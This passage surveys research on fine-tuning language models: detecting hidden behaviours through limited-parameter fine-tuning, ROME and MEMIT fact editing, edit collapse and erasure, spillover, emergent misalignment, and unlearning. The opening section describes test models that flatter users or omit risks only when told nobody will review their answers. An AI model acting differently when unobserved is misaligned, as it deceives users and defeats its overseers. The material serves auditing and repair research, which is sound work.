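A small fine-tuning run can reveal a difference that ordinary tests miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used such runs to look for hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in particular contexts. They fine-tuned each model on plain examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some form should need less change to show it in all contexts.

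The main test used five versions of Qwen3-8B with different hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or leaving out obvious risks. Each behaviour appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control models behaved well with the same prompts. Ten attacks designed to expose hidden behaviour did not distinguish the five models with hidden behaviours from their controls.

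The researchers then trained every model for 100 steps on 450 examples of the relevant behaviour, without the special system prompt, and updated 5% of the trainable weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned the broad form faster than its control. If either model in a pair were equally likely to learn faster, this result would occur about once in 32 attempts.

A model could learn a behaviour faster because it is easier to train on any behaviour. To check this, Kane and colleagues trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as well with 5% of the weights as with all of them, but this was not true for the other behaviours. None of the five learned laziness well in this test, even the model whose hidden behaviour was laziness.

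They also tested models that other researchers had made or released.

| Model tested | Suspected behaviour | Comparison | Share of weights that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven AuditBench models | Seven different behaviours | Original Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Lashing out and recommending hard drugs | 5–10% |

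AuditBench is a set of models with hidden behaviours, built for testing detection methods. The training examples used for these models were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly, so the test works without guessing the behaviour exactly. However, the researchers had chosen AuditBench models that showed their behaviours clearly. The models in the Gemma comparison also differ in many ways besides the behaviour.

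These conditions are still easier than a real audit, because each toy model has one known behaviour and closely matched controls, and an auditor usually has neither. The best share of weights to train also varied, from 3–10% for most of the toy behaviours to 10–50% for laziness. Training too few weights teaches the model nothing, and training too many lets the controls catch up. The researchers have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

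The method also doesn't predict the results of ordinary fine-tuning. A difference that is clear when training updates only 5% of the weights can disappear when it updates all of them. A trial can predict a planned run only if it uses the same kind of training and someone has checked that its early results agree with later ones.

### The conditions a forecast has to state

Each of these results applies to particular training conditions, so a forecast should state the checkpoint, optimizer, learning rate and training length used to test it. Sun and colleagues report that they trained several models with the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, on 20 to 40 batches containing the new text. They also varied the training length and found that surprise and priming were already related after the model had seen a text three times.

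Wang and colleagues' method has no input for the learning rate or the number of steps, so it gives the same forecast for one pass through the data as for ten, unless someone changes $\alpha$ to compensate. They tested it with three passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Even if a forecast matches the outcome under those settings, it may not match for a run on the same data with more steps or a higher learning rate.

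The optimizer and the checkpoint can matter just as much. Using the commutator to predict the better training order worked for short runs of plain SGD but not with AdamW. Safety text that protected refusals at an early checkpoint in OLMo's pretraining had almost no effect at a late one, so a forecast tested only on the early checkpoint would have wrongly predicted that the text would protect the later model's refusals too.

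## Repairing behaviour when the effect of a fix depends on the model

Developers also edit or fine-tune a model to correct a factual error or stop a harmful behaviour. A good repair changes the faulty behaviour, even when a user phrases the request differently, and leaves other behaviour unchanged. It also has to survive later training, and it saves work if the developer can reuse it on the model's next version. A repair can meet some of these criteria but not others.

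Researchers who edit facts mostly test the first two. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) lists their usual tests, which check whether the edited model gives the new answer, gives it when the question is rephrased, and keeps unrelated answers the same. It adds that a long series of edits can damage earlier edits, safety behaviour or the whole model, even if each edit passes these tests.

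### How ROME edits one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer about one subject. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, the researchers gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle-layer activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately.

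ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a store that turns a key (the activations entering it) into a value (its output). An edit has three steps:

1. Run the subject's name through the model after 50 short random prefixes, and average the activations that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. This average is the key $k_*$.
2. With all the weights frozen, use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages any change in what the model takes the subject to be.
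3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, records how large the entries of ordinary keys are and how they vary together. Suppose $W$ is the single row (1, 1) and $k_*$ is also (1, 1), so the current value is 2, and the new answer needs a value of 4. In ordinary text, the first entry of a key has a mean square of 4 and the second a mean square of 1, with no correlation between them. The formula adds (0.4, 1.6) to $W$. Adding (1, 1) would also have raised the value to 4, but it would have added 2 to the value for an unrelated subject with the key (2, 0), while ROME's edit adds only 0.8.

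Every quantity in the formula comes from the model at the time of the edit. The key depends on the layers before $W$, and $v_*$ depends on how the layers after $W$ use its output. If later training moves the subject's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), the edit adds 1.2 instead of 2, even if $W$ hasn't changed since the edit. The model may then give the old answer again. For the same reason, a developer can't expect a stored ROME edit to work on another model, but can run the three steps again on that model.

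On zsRE, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% of the time immediately afterwards.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Each edit in a series starts from the weights left by the earlier ones. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 with three methods descended from ROME. EMMET is a batched version of ROME, MEMIT relaxes the requirement that each key produce exactly the new value, and AlphaEdit adds a projection to MEMIT to protect existing knowledge. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked after the last batch on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts.

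| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 with early stopping | Llama 3 with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 81.0 | 49.7 | 88.4 | 65.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 61.1 | 72.7 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| EMMET | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |

MEMIT beat AlphaEdit on Llama 2 but did worse than it on Llama 3, so a developer who compared the methods on only one of these models could choose the wrong one for the other. MEMIT's 49.7% success rate also overstates how well it worked. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, and a model that had lost all knowledge of the subject might pass that test about half the time.

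Early stopping ends the search for $v_*$ as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one. Without it, the methods raise the new answer's probability too far. Llama 3 gave edited facts an average probability of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the method, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in pretraining. The norm (overall size) of the edited matrices also kept growing. After 10,000 edits, it had doubled with AlphaEdit and increased more than tenfold with MEMIT, so the outputs of these matrices could outweigh those of other layers. When Gupta and colleagues combined early stopping with a limit on this growth, they could make 10,000 edits without lowering scores on general tests.

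Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100 and tracked the damage round by round. The edits and the model's general abilities held up in the early rounds, got rapidly worse after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. A repair procedure that passes its tests after 500 edits can therefore ruin the model after 2,000.

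They link the collapse to the dominant directions in each edited matrix, those with the largest singular values. Random changes of a fixed size hurt general abilities most when made along these directions, and by round 20 the directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees. The corresponding part of the matrix changed sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so the rotation could partly be a symptom of the collapse. Their method, REVIVE, provides better evidence because it intervenes on each update, deleting the part that affects the original dominant directions. MEMIT with REVIVE still had a success rate of 83% on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. Deleting part of an update also makes it smaller, which may explain some of the benefit.

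Earlier edits can make later ones more likely to succeed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *More Edits, More Stable*, which studied editors that rescale each new edit using running statistics from the previous ones. Removing the rescaling causes immediate collapse. They also prove that, under certain conditions, successive updates become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size. The running statistics are part of the starting point for the next edit, much like an optimizer's memory, and a developer who saved only the weights would lose them.

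### Survival after fine-tuning

Even a single batch of edits may be lost in later training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited several models and then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits (*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, 2026). The table shows the success rate on zsRE after 1,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

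| Editing method | Model | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

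Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but destroyed most of those in Llama 2. LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning in GPT-J, where the edits lost about 15 points, and less in Llama 2. By contrast, edits made with MEND, which uses a small extra network to predict the weight change, lost 18 to 19 points after DoRA in all four models tested.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method stores them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising the fine-tuning loss. This explanation fits the results for GPT2-XL, where full fine-tuning erased AlphaEdit's edits but not MEMIT's. It doesn't explain why AlphaEdit's edits survived the same fine-tuning in GPT-J.

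The large differences between models are more trustworthy than any exact percentage, because some of the published figures are questionable. The same MEMIT results for Llama 2 appear under both zsRE and CounterFact, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The main claim is that LoRA fine-tuning undid 25.3% of successful AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J after 10,000 edits. But the success rate in that setting fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would mean losing at least 44% of the successful edits, so the two measures must count success differently.

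When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model often doesn't return to its old answer. The original model placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris, the edited model placed him in Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the edited model placed him in London. Fine-tuning also made some failed edits work. After an edit that should have changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model answered "United States", and it answered "English" only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits in the batch had been suppressing this one. A test that checks only whether the old answer has returned would miss the erased edit in the first example, and an average success rate can hide both changes.

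In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not changed. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, the success rate fell from 100% to 60.3%, even though the edited matrices stayed unchanged. The ROME formula predicts such a drop if training changes the keys that enter an edited matrix or the way later layers use its output. Freezing the edited weights is therefore not enough to protect an edit. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that training only some layers erases more edits than training all of them is doubtful. Training all layers left 90.6% of the edits intact in this comparison, but only 49% to 57% in their main results for Llama 2 after the same number of AlphaEdit edits.

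### Why a narrow correction changes other behaviour

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, give a geometric argument for why fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's outputs elsewhere. For example, suppose a developer wants to raise the output of a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, by 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent adds (1, 0) to the weights, the smallest change that works. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (3, 1) rises by 3, although (3, 1) is farther from the corrected input. The change in another input's output depends on how much the gradients of the two outputs overlap, which the tangent kernel measures.

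Keeping the weight change small doesn't help here, because the change is already as small as it can be. To correct the output for (1, 0) without changing the output for (3, 1), the developer would have to add (1, −3), which is about three times as long and lowers the output for (0, 1) by 3.

For a general network, Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on some evaluation set. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output for input $x$ with respect to the weights, before fine-tuning. The tangent space of the fine-tuning data contains every weight change that one can build by adding up gradients of the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction in that space that affects the evaluation set least:

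$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_x \|J_x v\|^2$$

where $v$ ranges over changes of length 1 in the tangent space. If $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples and $\sigma$ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the outputs on them, then for some constant $c$

$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The proof combines three facts. Correcting the errors requires a weight change of length at least about $\|r_0\|/\sigma$. Gradient descent keeps nearly all of that change inside the tangent space. Each unit of change inside the tangent space alters the outputs on the evaluation set by at least $\gamma$ on average.

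The result assumes a squared-error loss, far fewer examples than weights, gradient descent that fits the examples exactly, and the lazy regime, where gradients barely change during training. The bound gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because with more directions it is more likely that at least one hardly affects the evaluation set. The bound also does not distinguish unwanted spillover from spillover the developer wants, such as spillover to rephrasings of the corrected question in the evaluation set.

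Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, small two-layer networks and a network with one attention layer, all trained on artificial data. Spillover rose with the overlap between the fine-tuning and evaluation data. In the attention network, penalising weight changes reduced how far the weights moved, but much of the spillover remained when the overlap was large. Spillover was also greater on evaluation data that lay farther away, which they created by giving the inputs a larger spread. In a linear model, larger inputs produce larger outputs both before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the output also grows, which makes this result less surprising.

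These experiments did not use language models, and Awasthi and colleagues present their account of emergent misalignment as plausible rather than established. If it is right, the same narrow correction could change only the intended behaviour in one checkpoint but many behaviours in another, because the overlap depends on gradients at the starting weights.

### Removing a persona from activations and from weights

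Emergent misalignment is an extreme form of spillover. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to prevent it during harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and to repair it afterwards. Before this training, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, the persona subspace. Subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

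Projecting a subspace out of the activations $h$ replaces them with $h - BB^{\top}h$, where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Applying the same operation to the weight gradient prevents the trained matrices from changing along those directions, and the two methods gave completely different results.

| Where Nadaf removed the subspace | Broad misalignment | Comparison |
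|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Weight gradient, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Activations, only while the finished model answers | 36% lower | 1.6% higher with a random subspace |

The rows are not exact counterparts, because the activation experiments trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient experiment trained two. But each row has its own comparison, and the gradient projection clearly had no effect. Nadaf's explanation is that the weight changes responsible for the behaviour lie in other directions, and the rest of the network turns them into activity along the persona subspace. Removing that activity throughout training works regardless of which weights produce it.

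Three edits to the weights after fine-tuning also failed. The first subtracted the persona component from the update, but that component was only 0.3% of the update. The second was meant to remove the general disposition while keeping the model's ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced that ability more than the disposition. The third cleared the subspace from the matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations. To test whether the third edit had removed the disposition or hidden it, Nadaf injected the persona direction in increasing doses. Misaligned answers started to become more likely at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

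All three edits used the same method to translate the persona directions into weights, and the result overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. Their failure is good evidence against this kind of edit, but not against all weight edits. The tests also relied on the probabilities of prepared answers and did not include judged free responses.

The successful intervention had a major drawback, because it reduced the model's score for following its narrow training from 0.902 to 0.000. That training taught the model to give bad advice, so the projection may have removed either misalignment or the ability to represent any bad character. The random control had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace but didn't necessarily carry as much of the model's activity.

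Nadaf measured only one model, but cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same projection also reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. In one of their runs on a model with 7 billion weights, however, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimizer compensated for the steering. The same could happen with other fixes applied during training.

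### The return of forgotten knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to make a model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. Researchers can test whether the knowledge is gone by training the model further on harmless data that doesn't contain it. If the knowledge comes back, it must still have been in the model.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning restores erased knowledge in two-layer networks small enough to read the knowledge directly from the weights. The networks learned a formula made of several clauses, each true when a particular group of inputs is true. The researchers erased one clause by raising the loss on it (gradient ascent), subtracting an update vector, or training a student network to copy the original on everything else (distillation). They then fine-tuned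 each network for up to 60 passes through the data and counted how often the clause came back, meaning that the network recognized it at least 80% of the time.

| Erasure method | Recovered after training on other clauses only | Recovered after training on all clauses | Change in the pattern of the clause's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Subtracting an update vector | 83% | 100% | 0.004 |
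| Distillation | 0% | 0% | 1.013 |

The last column is a cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights have the same pattern and 1 if their patterns are unrelated. Gradient ascent and subtraction stopped the networks from recognizing the clause but left the pattern that encoded it in place. During later training, the weights moved almost exactly parallel to the change that had erased the clause. The measure doesn't distinguish backwards from forwards, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back. Further training therefore partly restored the earlier state of these networks as well as the behaviour. The distilled networks had a new encoding, and it was hard to add the clause to it even when the training data included the clause.

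Training on harmless data can also reverse unlearning in language models, where the mechanism is harder to see. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that every harmless dataset tested reversed unlearning to some degree, and that datasets closer to the forgotten material reversed it more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to shared sentence structure instead. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that some unlearning methods train neurons to suppress the knowledge, which remains in the model, and that later training can disturb those neurons.

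*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the tangent kernel to give a theoretical explanation of how training on text about a related topic can make forgotten answers more likely. This can happen if the text's gradients overlap more with the gradients of the forgotten answers than with those of the replacement answers. The explanation applies only to knowledge that the model gained in fine-tuning, because the kernel doesn't describe pretraining well.

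Recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, since a model can sometimes work out an answer from related facts. A better test compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data, and gives both the same further training. Neither model can give the forgotten answers at the start, so the two are matched checkpoints. If only the unlearned model recovers the answers, the difference must come from what unlearning left behind. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) proposes this test for models that store facts as links between entities. It also cites work on image classifiers, where training on the remaining data restored the forgotten classes after most unlearning methods, but not in retrained models. Retraining a large language model would usually be too expensive, but developers can run the test on a small one.

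### Realignment with harmless data

For emergent misalignment, the usual repair is further fine-tuning on good examples. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the outputs of an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought misalignment close to the level of the original model. A misaligned teacher had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, and its students ended up less misaligned than it was. The original model's training may make aligned behaviour easier to restore than to remove, though the dataset may also have been better suited to restoring it.

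A repaired model can behave like the original while still differing from it internally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tracked an internal "toxic persona" feature whose activity contributes to misalignment. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, fine-tuning on correct health information reduced the feature's activity, but not to its original level. Testing whether the remaining activity makes the model easier to misalign again would require a second round of harmful training.

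*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated rounds of fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data. At first, a handful of harmless examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the meaning the same, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Harmless data could still repair the behaviour, but the repair didn't protect the models against the next round of harmful data.

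### Checks before and after a repair

Developers can learn most about a repair by applying it to several checkpoints, such as one from before midtraining, one from after it, and the model they intend to release. At each checkpoint, they should compare scores on the faulty behaviour and on unrelated tasks before and after the repair. If a stored update fails on a checkpoint, they should rerun ROME or the fine-tuning on that checkpoint, since direct fine-tuning worked on OLMo 2 checkpoints that a transferred update had damaged.

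A repair needs a new test after each later stage of training, even when the new data is unrelated to the repair. Preference training on helpfulness eroded refusals, and training on commonsense questions erased factual edits. The test should use the same prompts each time and compare the answers one by one, because an average can stay the same while some repairs fail and others start to work. It should also include a copy of the model that received the same later training but not the repair. If that copy now behaves well too, the later training may have fixed the fault by itself.

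The number of prompts limits what these tests can detect. If a repair works on 90% of prompts, the standard error of the measured success rate is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.5 with 400. A long series of edits also needs tests along the way, because the damage can appear late.

Developers should keep the data, training settings and test prompts used for a repair, so that they can compute a new weight change for the next version of the model or restore the repair if later training erases it. For factual edits, this means keeping the list of facts and the rephrased questions. For realignment, it means keeping the good examples and a matched set of harmless control data, so that a later team can tell whether a second repair works for the same reason as the first.
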